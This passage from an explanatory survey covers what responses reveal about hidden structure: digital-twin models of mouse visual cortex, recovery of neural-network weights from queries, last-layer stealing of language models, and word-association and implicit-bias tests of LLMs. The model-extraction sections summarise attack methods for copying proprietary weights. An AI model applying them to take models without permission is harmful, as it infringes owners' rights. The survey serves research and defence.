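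In many cells, the 20 images followed a pattern nobody had described before. One part of the receptive field needed a fixed coarse shape, while the other responded to almost any piece of a particular fine texture. Ding and colleagues suggest that such cells help find the borders of objects, where texture often changes abruptly. An experimenter moving bars across a screen would probably not have found this pattern. Photographs would rarely have shown it either, since only 0.006 percent of 41 million patches reached 85 percent of the maximum in the network.

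### Large models of mouse visual cortex

The 2019 networks were trained on one animal at a time. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained one shared network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, which captured the responses of about 66,000 cells to natural videos. For each new mouse, they kept the shared part fixed and fitted only the parts that deal with eye position, the animal's state and the individual cells.

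They scored the predictions by their correlation with the recorded responses, divided by the highest correlation possible given the noise. For four new mice, the shared network needed less than 30 minutes of video per mouse to reach a median score of 0.65. Networks trained from scratch on each mouse needed more than an hour. The shared network also predicted responses to kinds of stimulus it had never trained on, such as moving dots and drifting Gabor patches. For the patches, it reached 0.55 after 16 minutes of ordinary video.

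Researchers call such a model a *digital twin*, because they can run experiments on it that would take too long in the animal. Wang and colleagues checked this use by measuring the angle that each cell responded to best, once in the mouse and once in the model. The two angles typically differed by 4 degrees among the 11 percent of cells with the strongest preference, and by 7 degrees among the 43 percent with at least a moderate preference.

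In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) used recordings of more than 2.3 million cells from 73 mice. Their model beat the winners of two public competitions for predicting mouse responses, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.33, compared with the winners' 0.33 and 0.29. These correlations are lower than Wang's partly because they compare predictions with responses to single presentations and are not corrected for noise. Increasing the model's size beyond 80 million parameters improved predictions little, whereas adding recordings kept improving them. Willeke and colleagues concluded that the field is limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power.

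High scores often exclude the cells that are hardest to predict. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of monkeys, kept only digital twins whose predictions correlated above 0.4 with the average recorded response, which left 84 percent of the cells in V1 and 52 percent in V4. The mouse study *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* recorded 29,608 cells and analysed the 14,504 that responded consistently to repeated images. This is reasonable because nobody can test a prediction against pure noise, but the twin then describes only part of the tissue.

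Researchers have also begun to use predictions as data. *Decoding spatial and semantic information from large-scale visual cortical activity* (2026) describes a virtual population of 116,705 mouse cells, assembled from the predicted responses of cells recorded in different experiments. The paper states that this is not a simultaneous biological recording. Any error that the predictive models share will appear in the virtual population, and adding more virtual cells will not remove it.

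### From prediction to wiring

The best evidence that cells' responses are related to their anatomy comes from MICrONS, a project that recorded more than 70,000 cells in one mouse and then imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue with an electron microscope. The images show about 500 million synapses, the contacts through which cells signal to each other. Wang and colleagues fitted their model to the recordings without giving it any anatomical information. The fitted model describes how each cell responds with 512 weights.

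From these weights alone, a simple classifier correctly identified which of four visual areas a cell belonged to 68 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. It identified the cell's type, out of 11 types defined by shape, 32 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent by chance. Adding the weights to a classifier that already used the cell's depth improved its predictions, so the weights reflect more than the greater noise in recordings from deeper cells. A companion study found that the weights also help predict which cells connect, even after accounting for the distance between their branches.

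So a cell's responses carry information about its place in the circuit. But the classifier was wrong about the type of two cells in three, and researchers needed the electron microscope images to establish how responses relate to connections. Two cells can respond alike because one drives the other, or because both receive the same signals. OmniMouse could predict a cell's activity from 256 other cells without any video, with a correlation of 0.29, but some of that correlation could come from changes in the mouse's alertness that affect unconnected cells together.

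Ding and colleagues likewise used the model to estimate how wide a range of images excites each cell in the upper layers of V1, and the microscope images to see which cells connect. Cells that received a connection tended to respond to a wider range of images than the cells that sent it. This fits the old idea that cells build tolerance by pooling signals from more selective cells, but the pattern is a tendency across many pairs and does not show what any one connection does.

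The internal activity of a predictive network is a poorer guide to the neuron. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, trained eight networks to predict the same V1 recordings from three freely moving mice. The networks differed only in the part that processes the image. Two predicted the cells' activity about equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. Lima and colleagues then froze both networks and trained a simple readout to identify which of eight angles a grating had from each network's internal activity. The readout was right 78 percent of the time for the first network and 61 percent for the second, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

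Across all eight networks, those that predicted better also tended to have a better readout (a correlation of 0.79). But someone who examined only one of the two similar networks could still have drawn the wrong conclusion about how much information the mouse's cells carry about angles. Lima and colleagues say that digital twins are not mechanistic models of the cortical circuit, but value them because an experimenter can measure every unit's response to any stimulus, which is not possible in a mouse.

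## Recovering a neural network's weights from its answers

Neuroscientists cannot observe a cell's filter directly, so they check a fitted model against more recordings or against anatomy. The owner of an artificial neural network, however, can compare every recovered weight with the true value stored in the network's file.

An artificial network computes its output using *weights*, numbers that training adjusts. One common building block is the *ReLU neuron*, short for rectified linear unit. With one input x, such a neuron adds

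a·max(0, wx + b)

to the output. It multiplies the input by a weight w and adds a number b, called the bias. If the result is negative, the neuron is off and passes on 0. Otherwise it is on and passes on the result, which the network multiplies by an outgoing weight a. The graph therefore has a flat piece and a sloping piece, which meet at x = −b/w. That point is the *bend*. Anyone who can choose x and record the output can look for it, because everywhere else the output changes at a steady rate.

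### Different weights, same function

Compare a neuron with (a, w, b) = (2, 3, −6) and one with (6, 1, −2):

| x | 2·max(0, 3x − 6) | 6·max(0, x − 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| 4 | 2 × 6 = 12 | 6 × 2 = 12 |

Both stay at 0 until x = 2 and then climb by 6 for every unit of x. Multiplying w and b by any positive number and dividing a by the same number never changes the output. Swapping two neurons along with their weights doesn't change it either, because the network adds up its neurons' contributions. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! possible orders, a number with more than 1,100 digits.

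Scaling and reordering are symmetries, like the renaming of states in Moore's machines, so no choice of inputs can recover the weights more precisely than up to order and scale. Because of scaling, the responses determine one fewer quantity for each hidden neuron, meaning one between the input and the output. A network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 weights and biases, so its responses can determine at most 10 independent quantities.

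Some networks are more ambiguous than this. A bend marks the place where a neuron switches, but not the side on which it is on. For instance, 2·max(0, 3x − 6) and 2·max(0, 6 − 3x) have the same bend and differ by 6x − 12, which is a straight line. The experimenter can usually work out the side from the straight pieces, but in some networks the straight lines cancel:

max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x) = max(0, −x) + max(0, x − 1) + 1

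At x = 2 the left side is 2 + 0 and the right side is 0 + 1 + 1. The neuron that bends at 0 is on for positive x in one network and for negative x in the other, yet the two networks give the same output for every input. This match depends on the exact weights. If that neuron's slope were 1.1 instead of 1, the outputs would differ.

### Reading the layers from the bends

With two inputs, x and y, a neuron in the first layer switches along a straight line such as 3x + 2y = 6. Neurons in later layers receive the outputs of earlier ones, so the lines where they switch are themselves bent. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, used this to tell the layers apart. Here is a small case:

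- The first layer has p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, y).
- The second layer has r = max(0, p + 2q − 2) and s = max(0, p + q + 1).
- The output is r + s.

Neuron s is always on, because p and q are never negative, so it has no bend of its own. It keeps the bends of p and q visible in the output where r is off. The place where r switches depends on which first-layer neurons are on:

| Region | p | q | r switches along |
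|---|---|---|---|
| x negative, y positive | 0 | y | y = 1 |
| both positive | x | y | x + 2y = 2 |
| x positive, y negative | x | 0 | x = 2 |
| both negative | 0 | 0 | nowhere |

An experimenter who mapped every bend in the output would find two complete straight lines, x = 0 and y = 0. The third line runs level at y = 1, slopes down from (0, 1) to (2, 0) and then drops vertically. It changes direction where it crosses the two straight lines, so its neuron must be in a later layer. If the experimenter scales p and q to a slope of 1, the sloping piece falls by 1 for every 2 units of x, so the weight from q to r is twice the weight from p.

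Rolnick and Körding proved that this holds at any depth, except for a set of weight settings with probability zero. A neuron's boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. If the boundaries of every two connected neurons cross somewhere, the boundaries determine the architecture and the weights of the hidden layers, up to the order and scale of the neurons. The proof assumes that every switch is visible in the output.

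If the crossing condition fails, a weight may be impossible to recover from the responses. Suppose a network with a single input x has p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, −x) in its first layer, followed by r = max(0, q + vp − 1), where v is a negative weight. When p is positive, q is 0, so r is 0 for any negative v. When p is 0, v has no effect on r. The responses are therefore the same whether v is −1 or −1,000. The boundary of r is at x = −1 and that of p is at x = 0, so they never meet. Unlike the coincidence with slopes of 1, this ambiguity remains after small changes to all the weights.

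### What experimenters have recovered

In 1994, before ReLU networks were common, Charles Fefferman proved that the function computed by a network of smooth neurons determines its architecture and weights, apart from symmetries of this kind. The proof needs suitable assumptions and exact knowledge of the function, as *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) points out, whereas an experimenter has only a finite number of rounded responses.

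Oh et al. (2017) took a statistical approach in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*. They trained thousands of networks to read handwritten digits, all built on one template, then trained another network to predict an unfamiliar network's design from its responses to 100 images. This second network predicted 12 attributes, such as the number of layers and the training algorithm, with an average accuracy of 73.4 percent, compared with 34.9 percent for chance. It detected one type of layer 95 percent of the time but could hardly tell a single network from a group of networks working together (54 percent, compared with 50 for chance). Its predictions depend on the candidate class, because it was trained only on networks built on this template.

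*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats a network like a cipher whose secret key is its weights. The method used bends in the network's output to recover the roughly 100,000 weights and biases of a digit-reading network from about 3 million inputs, in under an hour. The copy's output was never off by more than about 3 parts in 100 million. The method assumes that the experimenter knows the architecture, can submit any input, and sees the complete output, computed with 64-bit precision.

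For several years nobody could recover weights much past the third hidden layer. A 2024 paper reported success with eight layers of 256 neurons, but its experiments started from the absolute values of the weights and recovered only the signs. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, identified two causes of the difficulty. In deep layers, the equations for a neuron's weights often contained too little independent information to determine them. Bends from even deeper layers could also be mistaken for bends from the layer under study. After dealing with both problems, they recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers, though only eight neurons per layer. The copies came within 0.036 percent of the original output on 73 percent of the input space.

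The task is harder when the experimenter sees only the predicted label and no score. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) covers this case for networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and describes how errors in the weights of early layers accumulate in later ones. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) used far more information than an outsider would have, including the network's internal activity, but recovered none of the ReLU neurons in the deepest hidden layer of their largest synthetic network. With *Leaky ReLU* neurons, which pass on a small fraction of a negative result instead of 0, they recovered between 51 and 57. This is probably because a leaky neuron never completely blocks the signal from earlier layers.

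A copy can also imitate a network well and still have the wrong weights. Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, trained copies of a network with one hidden layer of 512 smooth neurons and about 407,000 weights and biases. Copies trained on 60,000 images of digits had an average squared error of about 0.0001 on those images. On pictures of clothing the error was about 5, and the recovered weights were mostly wrong.

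The plain digits, like the engineer's constant input, were too uniform to distinguish one candidate from another, and rotating or flipping them did not solve the problem. Adding random noise to each pixel also failed, because the increases and decreases over 784 pixels largely cancelled and the input to each hidden neuron barely changed. The team then made two noisy versions of every image, one with noise that only raised pixel values and one with noise that only lowered them. With these 180,000 images they recovered the weights almost exactly.

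### What the responses determine

Exact knowledge of a ReLU network's function is sometimes enough to determine its weights, up to the order and scale of its neurons. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that if the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, the architecture has an open set of weight settings that are identifiable in this sense. "Open" means that each of these settings can change slightly in any direction and remain identifiable, so weights drawn at random from a normal distribution have some chance of being identifiable.

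The "most" in the title refers to architectures, not weight settings. For a given architecture, identifiable settings might be common or rare, and training does not necessarily lead to them. Grillo and Montúfar also constructed an open set of ReLU network settings that cannot be identified even though no smaller version of the network computes the same function. By contrast, for finite-state machines and linear systems, the smallest system with a given behaviour is unique up to symmetry.

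*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) gives a sufficient number of responses for networks whose output is an *analytic* function of the inputs and weights, which means that it is so smooth that its values in one small region determine it everywhere. If such a network has q weights and biases, almost any choice of 2q + 1 inputs is enough. Two networks of the same architecture that respond identically to all of them respond identically to every input. The 512-neuron network above is of this type, and for it 2q + 1 is 814,101. In practice 180,000 inputs were enough, which is consistent with the theorem because 2q + 1 inputs are sufficient for every possible pair of networks but not always necessary. The theorem also assumes exact responses, and it identifies the function, not the weights.

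For ReLU networks, no finite list of inputs works. Three neurons can produce a small hat:

max(0, x − 0.4) − 2·max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, x − 0.6)

Suppose a network's output is 0 up to x = 0.4, rises to 0.1 at x = 0.5, and is 0 again from x = 0.6 onwards. An experimenter who tried no input between 0.4 and 0.6 could not distinguish it from a network that always outputs 0. Any finite list of inputs leaves gaps, and a network's output can have a bump narrow enough to fit into one. Sarangi and colleagues therefore proved only that, with enough randomly drawn inputs, any network that matches all the responses is probably close to the original on average, for inputs drawn in the same way.

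An experimenter who can record every layer needs far fewer test inputs. For suitable analytic neurons and almost all weight settings, one more than the width of the widest layer is enough. The widest layer of the 512-neuron network is its input layer, with 784 units, so it needs 785 test inputs instead of 814,101. These recordings determine the weights as well as the function.

### Two models with the same scores

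A language model turns the text so far into a hidden state. It then multiplies this list of numbers by a matrix, the *readout*, to get a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, considered two models that give identical scores for every input, however differently they work inside. They assumed that:

- the final hidden states of both models have the same number of entries, d
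- the hidden states fill all d dimensions instead of lying in a flat slice of them
- neither readout ignores any direction, which in technical terms means that both have rank d.

Under these assumptions, exactly one invertible linear map turns the final hidden states of one model into those of the other. Every direction in the second model's hidden state affects its scores, so that hidden state is a linear function of the scores. The scores are a linear function of the first model's hidden state, so the second model's hidden state is too. If the readouts also add a constant to each score, the map may include a fixed shift. When the scores agree only approximately, the linear relation is also approximate, and the error can be large if some direction in either hidden state barely affects the scores.

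A linear map can change how similar two hidden states look. Suppose one model's hidden state is (h₁, h₂) and another's is (10h₁ + 10h₂, h₁ − h₂), with a readout that undoes the difference so that both models give the same answers. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles in the first model, but in the second they become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are about 11 degrees apart. This affects comparisons between a model's word choices and the angles between its hidden states.

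### Counting the dimensions of the output

The scores also reveal something about a single model. Here is a toy model with a hidden state of two numbers and a vocabulary of four words:

| Text | Hidden state | "tea" | "cup" | "rain" | "hat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| C | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

An outsider sees only the four columns of scores. Row C is twice row A minus row B, and the scores for any further text will also be a weighted sum of A and B. The table therefore has *rank* 2, meaning that we can pick at most two rows such that neither is a weighted sum of the other. This is also the width of the hidden state. The same argument applies to a real model, which may have tens of thousands of scores and a much narrower hidden state.

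Nicholas Carlini and others published this method in 2024, and Khilar's *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) analysed its limits. The rank can be lower than the width of the hidden state. For GPT-2 Small, for example, the width is 768 but the rank was 757, because the hidden states effectively used fewer directions than were available. Responses cannot reveal a direction that the inputs never reach, as Kalman found for linear systems.

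The outsider can also recover the readout matrix, up to a change of coordinates. Many models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the readout, which puts every hidden state on a sphere. The readout maps this sphere to an ellipsoid, whose shape determines the matrix up to a rotation or reflection. Both preserve angles, so for these models the scores determine how similar two final hidden states are.

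*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the scores slightly to keep outsiders from estimating the rank accurately, without making the model less useful. Random noise may not be enough. Khilar added noise to the scores of a toy model with a hidden state of 64 numbers, and the estimated rank was still 64 even when the noise was about as large as the scores. The error in the recovered readout matrix grew in proportion to the noise.

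### Why the inference stops at one layer

The bend-based method lets an experimenter recover a network layer by layer. Khilar used a toy model with one more layer to test whether an outsider who has recovered a language model's readout could also continue to the next layer. A matrix maps the toy model's eight input numbers to a hidden state of 64 numbers. The hidden state passes through 32 smooth neurons, and the model adds their output back to it.

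The weights going into those neurons form a table of 32 × 64 = 2,048 numbers. The hidden states that reach the neurons occupy only 8 of the 64 directions, so the weights along the other 56 have no effect, and 1,792 of the table's 2,048 dimensions can vary without changing any score. Similarly, if a neuron computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and x₂ is always 0, no response depends on w₂. The scores don't determine the number of neurons either, because two added neurons with identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights cancel.

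The rank was also misleading. It was 40, although only eight numbers had gone in. One number, the angle, locates any point on a circle, yet no straight line contains the whole circle. Similarly, the 32 neurons curve an eight-dimensional set of hidden states so that it spans 40 dimensions. When Khilar measured the dimension within small neighbourhoods, it was 7 or 8. Comparing the two figures gives an outsider a clue that another nonlinear layer exists, but doesn't reveal its weights.

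Khilar concluded that the responses lack the information needed to recover the weights below the last layer, so a better algorithm would not help. The evidence comes from toy models, and Khilar leaves open whether a general theorem holds for realistic ones.

The obstacle also depends on the allowed inputs. Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, recovered a complete block with over a million weights, of the kind that language models stack by the dozen. It consists of *attention*, which mixes information from earlier positions in the text into the current one, followed by a layer of 1,024 neurons. The experimenter could feed in any lists of numbers up to a size limit, rather than words, and so could reach every direction. The experimenter also knew the architecture and saw all 256 numbers of the block's final output.

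The copy's error was about 2 parts in 10¹⁵ with 64-bit arithmetic and between 0.1 and 0.8 percent with the two 16-bit formats. The largest blocks took 0.26 to 0.47 inputs per weight. Each response contained 256 numbers, so that is roughly 70 to 120 recorded numbers per weight.

Even with this much access, some of the matrices inside attention cannot be identified. Attention uses the query and key matrices only through their product, and different pairs of matrices can have the same product, just as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 both equal 12, so Zheng and colleagues recovered the product. Attention also usually runs in several parallel *heads*, each with its own way of weighting earlier positions. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that queries to the model can recover a single head but cannot in general identify the weights of several. For example, if two heads weight the positions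 identically, and one multiplies the result by 3 and the other by 4, they behave like a single head that multiplies by 7. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) therefore merges such heads before recovering them.

Zheng and colleagues worked with one synthetic block at a time. They cite concurrent work by Lin and others that recovers several stacked layers, but only in small synthetic models and with high-precision outputs for every position. Someone using a commercial language model can enter only text and, at best, sees scores produced after the final block.

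## Word association tests on language models, checked against their hidden states

Researchers who give word association tests to language models can often compare the answers with what happens inside the model, which Galton and Jung could not do with people. A language model scores candidates for the next word, or fragment of a word, and a program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In each run, the text passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new hidden state for every word. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can record these hidden states along with the answers.

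Recovering a language model's last layer requires numerical scores, which companies can hide. A word association test needs only the words the model writes. If those words reliably reflected the hidden states, outsiders could learn something about the inside of any model they can query.

### Mapping 5,000 nouns

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, tested this on eight models with published weights: Falcon 3, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, two Mistral models, Phi-4, Qwen 2.5 and Rnj-1. Each has between 7 and 14 billion weights. They chose 5,000 common English nouns and gave every model two tasks:

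- In *free association*, the model sees one noun, the cue, and writes five single words that come to mind. The researchers repeated this 126 times per cue, for 630 answers.
- In *forced choice*, the model sees the cue and 16 other nouns, and picks the two most closely related to it. The researchers shuffled the other 4,999 nouns and dealt them into 313 groups, so that each one appeared once as a candidate. Two picks per group make 626 answers.

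The whole experiment took more than 17.5 million trials, about 12.5 million of them forced choice.

To turn the answers into a map of meanings, the researchers made a table with a row for each cue and a column for each answer, as psychologists do with human norms. In forced choice, a cell is 1 if the model picked that noun for that cue and 0 if it did not. Here is a miniature version with invented picks:

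| Cue | leash | fur | vet | garage | wheel | road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The "garage" in the cat's row is there because the model has to pick something even when the candidates fit badly.

Two cues are similar if they get similar answers. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, which is the sum of the products of matching cells in the two rows, divided by the product of the rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared cells. Every row here has three 1s, giving it a length of √3, so the cosine is the number of shared picks divided by 3. Dog and cat get 2/3, or 0.67, cat and car get 0.33, and dog and car get 0. In the real tables, the researchers first reduced the weight of answers that many cues get, using the same correction that psychologists apply to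 answers like "money".

They then did the same with the hidden states. At each layer, they subtracted the nouns' average hidden state from each noun's hidden state and computed the cosine for every pair of nouns. Without the subtraction, even unrelated words would look alike, because a model's hidden states all point in roughly the same direction.

Every pair of nouns now has one similarity from the answers and another from the hidden states. For the miniature example, with invented hidden states, they might look like this:

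| Pair | From answers | From hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| cat, car | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| dog, car | 0 | 0.20 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.96. This method, called *representational similarity analysis*, compares only similarities, so it works even though the two kinds of row have different lengths and their entries mean different things. For the same reason, it cannot recover the hidden states themselves, since applying the same rotation to every hidden state would leave all the cosines unchanged.

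With 5,000 nouns there are about 12.5 million pairs, and Schiekiera and colleagues sampled 500,000 of them. A word's hidden state also depends on the text around it, so they tried four kinds of text. The correlations below are averages over all layers and all eight models:

| Text around the noun | Forced choice | Free association |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary sentences from the web, averaged | 0.35 | 0.14 |
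| A question about the noun's meaning | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| The forced-choice instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| The free-association instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| **Average** | **0.43** | **0.18** |

Forced choice was clearly the better guide to the hidden similarities, but its correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18 percent of their variation. The other test's correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3 percent.

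The layer that best matched the forced-choice answers depended on the surrounding text. The match peaked about 30 percent of the way through the network with a question or a task prompt, and at about 72 percent with ordinary sentences, which is roughly layers 10 and 23 in a 32-layer model. The average correlation also varied by model and context, from 0.55 for Gemma 2 with the forced-choice instructions to 0.08 for Qwen 2.5 with ordinary sentences. There is therefore no single internal map for the answers to match, and any reported correlation depends on the investigator's choice of layer and context.

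### Whether the answers show anything particular to the model

Any method that rates "dog" and "cat" as similar will agree somewhat with a language model's hidden states. Schiekiera and colleagues therefore compared the answers with three other sources of similarity. Similarities from FastText and BERT, two older systems trained on text, correlated with the hidden states at 0.20 and 0.11. The third source, the average of the hidden similarities in the other seven models, correlated at 0.74.

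The arrangement of common nouns in a model's hidden states is therefore closer to the arrangement in other models' hidden states than to the one inferred from its own answers. Examining the hidden states of a few public models would be a better way to guess how a closed model arranges common nouns than asking the closed model 1.5 million forced-choice questions.

The researchers also measured how much the answers add to the other sources. They fitted a formula on 4,000 nouns to predict hidden similarity from FastText, BERT, the other models and the two sets of answers, then tested it on pairs of the remaining 1,000 nouns. The formula accounted for 56.9 percent of the variation without the answers and 58.7 percent with them, and nearly all of the gain came from forced choice. The gain was much larger in some cases, such as 15.9 points for Gemma 2 with ordinary sentences. But when the researchers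 did not subtract the average hidden state, the average gain from forced choice was only 0.4 points.

The answers differ from model to model. A simple classifier that was given a cue's similarity to 1,000 other nouns, as measured by forced choice, was 99.96 percent accurate at identifying which of the eight models had answered. With free association it was 58.7 percent accurate, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Forced choice is therefore a good way to recognise a model, but the differences between the answers need not come from differences in how the models arrange meanings. For instance, about 13 percent of the smaller Mistral model's forced-choice trials produced no usable answer even after several retries, compared with 1 to 4 percent for the others.

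As the previous section showed, two models can give identical scores while the angles between their hidden states differ, so in principle no number of answers can determine the map. But the eight models had similar maps, probably because similar networks learned from similar text, and this regularity makes the inference from answers reasonable. A model trained very differently could break this regularity without any sign in its answers.

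### Why forced choice did better

The two tasks collected almost the same number of answers per cue, but the 630 free-association answers contained only about 22 different words on average, while the 626 forced-choice picks were all different. Two rows of the free-association table therefore often share few or no answers, so their cosine is close to 0 whether the cues are distantly related or unrelated. In forced choice, the model has to compare the cue with every other noun, including weakly related ones, and the results always fall in the same 5,000 columns.

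The effect of compressing the tables supports this explanation. When the researchers compressed the free-association table into fewer columns, so that rows with related answers could overlap, it matched the hidden states better. Compressing the forced-choice table made little difference. The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. The forced-choice prompt asked for words that were "most similar or closely related", which is close to what a cosine measures, while the free-association prompt asked for whatever came to mind first. For example, "dog" readily brings "leash" to mind, though a leash is not much like a dog.

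Free association can reveal even less in models that strongly favour one answer. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, gave three models 490 cues from the English Small World of Words norms, 100 times each. They varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the program picks a less likely candidate. The table shows how many different first answers a cue received on average:

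| Respondents | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 38.4 | – |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 14.5 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6.8 | 27.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 1.4 | 2.6 |

Given the word "beach", 47 percent of people answered "sand", while Qwen gave that answer every time. Asking Qwen 100 times yields little more than asking once, although the network also computes a probability for every other word. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to one typical person. Raising the temperature made the two smaller models' answers more varied but also less typical of people, so no setting reproduced the answers of a human group. Three models are too few to determine whether size or something else made Qwen's answers so uniform.

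### Networks built from a model's answers

Despite these limits, free association is useful because people and models can do the same task. In *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 12,000 cues from the human norms to Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku. In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025), part of the same team linked each cue to its answers to form one network for people and one for each model. They used these networks to compare social stereotypes.

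Their measure is *spreading activation*. It imitates the way that hearing "hospital" makes it easier to recognise "doctor":

1. Give one word, such as "woman", a quantity of activation.
2. At each step, every word keeps half of its activation and divides the rest among its neighbours, in proportion to the strength of the links.
3. After a fixed number of steps, read off how much has reached a target word such as "doctor".
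4. Start again from "man" and compare.

Suppose "woman" starts with 100 units and links to "nurse" with strength 30 and to "child" with strength 10. After one step, "woman" has 50 units, "nurse" 37.5 and "child" 12.5. At the next step, "nurse" passes on 18.75 units, some of which may reach "doctor". If more reaches "doctor" from "man" than from "woman", the network links doctors more closely with men.

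Some evidence supports using spreading activation as a stand-in for reaction time. In earlier work, the activation that reached a word correlated with how quickly people recognised it after seeing the word where the activation started. This held for networks built from people's answers and for networks built from models' answers.

The method depends on how many answers the networks contain. After the researchers removed rare links, a word had 26 neighbours on average in the human network, 28 in Llama's, 20 in Mistral's and 8 in Haiku's. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the dataset's creators did not report the sampling temperature. Haiku may therefore have fewer associations, or the sampling may just have rarely produced anything but its most likely answer.

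### Pairing words with names

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the Implicit Association Test for models that avoid stereotypes when asked about them directly. The prompt gives the model a list of words in random order and two names, such as Julia and Ben, and tells it to write one of the names after each word. Half of the words concern careers, such as "salary" and "office", and half family, such as "home" and "wedding". The prompt never mentions men or women.

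The score adds up two shares and subtracts 1:

score = (share of career words given to Ben) + (share of family words given to Julia) − 1

Suppose the model gives Ben 6 of 7 career words and Julia 5 of 7 family words. The score is 6/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.57. A model that fully follows the stereotype scores 1, and one that fully reverses it scores −1. Writing "Ben" after every word gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so a general preference for one name does not count as stereotyping. Tossing a coin for each word also gives 0 on average, but the score from a single list of 14 words would typically be off by about 0.27, so researchers run the test many times.

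An earlier version of the article, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), tested eight models for 21 stereotypes, 15 of which appeared consistently. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) extended the test to "cisgender" and "transgender" in English and Spanish. The seven models, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, showed no bias when asked directly but in most cases paired the negative words with "transgender".

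### The effect of reasoning

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call *reasoning*. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the pairing test to four families of models with and without it. They used the fifteen consistent stereotypes and ran each test 50 times. The average scores were:

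| Family | Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut the GPT and Claude scores by more than two thirds and hardly changed the Gemini and Llama scores. The comparison is cleanest for Claude and Gemini, because a setting turns reasoning on and off in the same model. The GPT comparison is between GPT-4.1 and o3, which may differ in other ways. Llama has no such setting, so Apsel and Jones added "let's think step by step" to its prompt. They also kept the instruction to write nothing except the pairs, which left Llama little room to reason. Its result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

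The effect depended on the topic. Claude's score for careers and family fell from 0.995 to 0.03, and the GPT score for race and guilt fell from 0.998 to 0.09. The scores for light and dark skin stayed near 1 in every model family, perhaps because "light" and "dark" also have good and bad meanings unrelated to people. Some scores became negative. Claude mostly gave words such as "command" and "dominant" to men's names without reasoning (0.70), but tended to give them to women's names with reasoning (−0.25). A weaker association would bring a score towards zero but not below it, so here the model was probably correcting for the stereotype.

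Apsel and Jones then tested whether reasoning weakens associations in general. They used words that are neutral in meaning but usually appear with positive or negative words, such as "restore" (peace, health) and "cause" (damage, illness). The models rated the two kinds similarly, but the comparison used only eight words and could easily have missed a moderate difference. In the pairing test, the models without reasoning tended to match words like "restore" with pleasant words like "joy", and words like "cause" with unpleasant ones like "greed".

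Reasoning did not significantly change these scores in any model family, though those of the GPT and Claude models rose slightly. If reasoning disrupted all associations, it should have lowered these scores too. Apsel and Jones think it probably brings in values that developers taught the models in later training, which covers stereotypes but not the words that usually appear with "cause". They could not see inside the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so they could not tell whether those values shape the answer from the start or suppress a stereotyped answer that the model has already formed.

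### Separating refusals from mistakes

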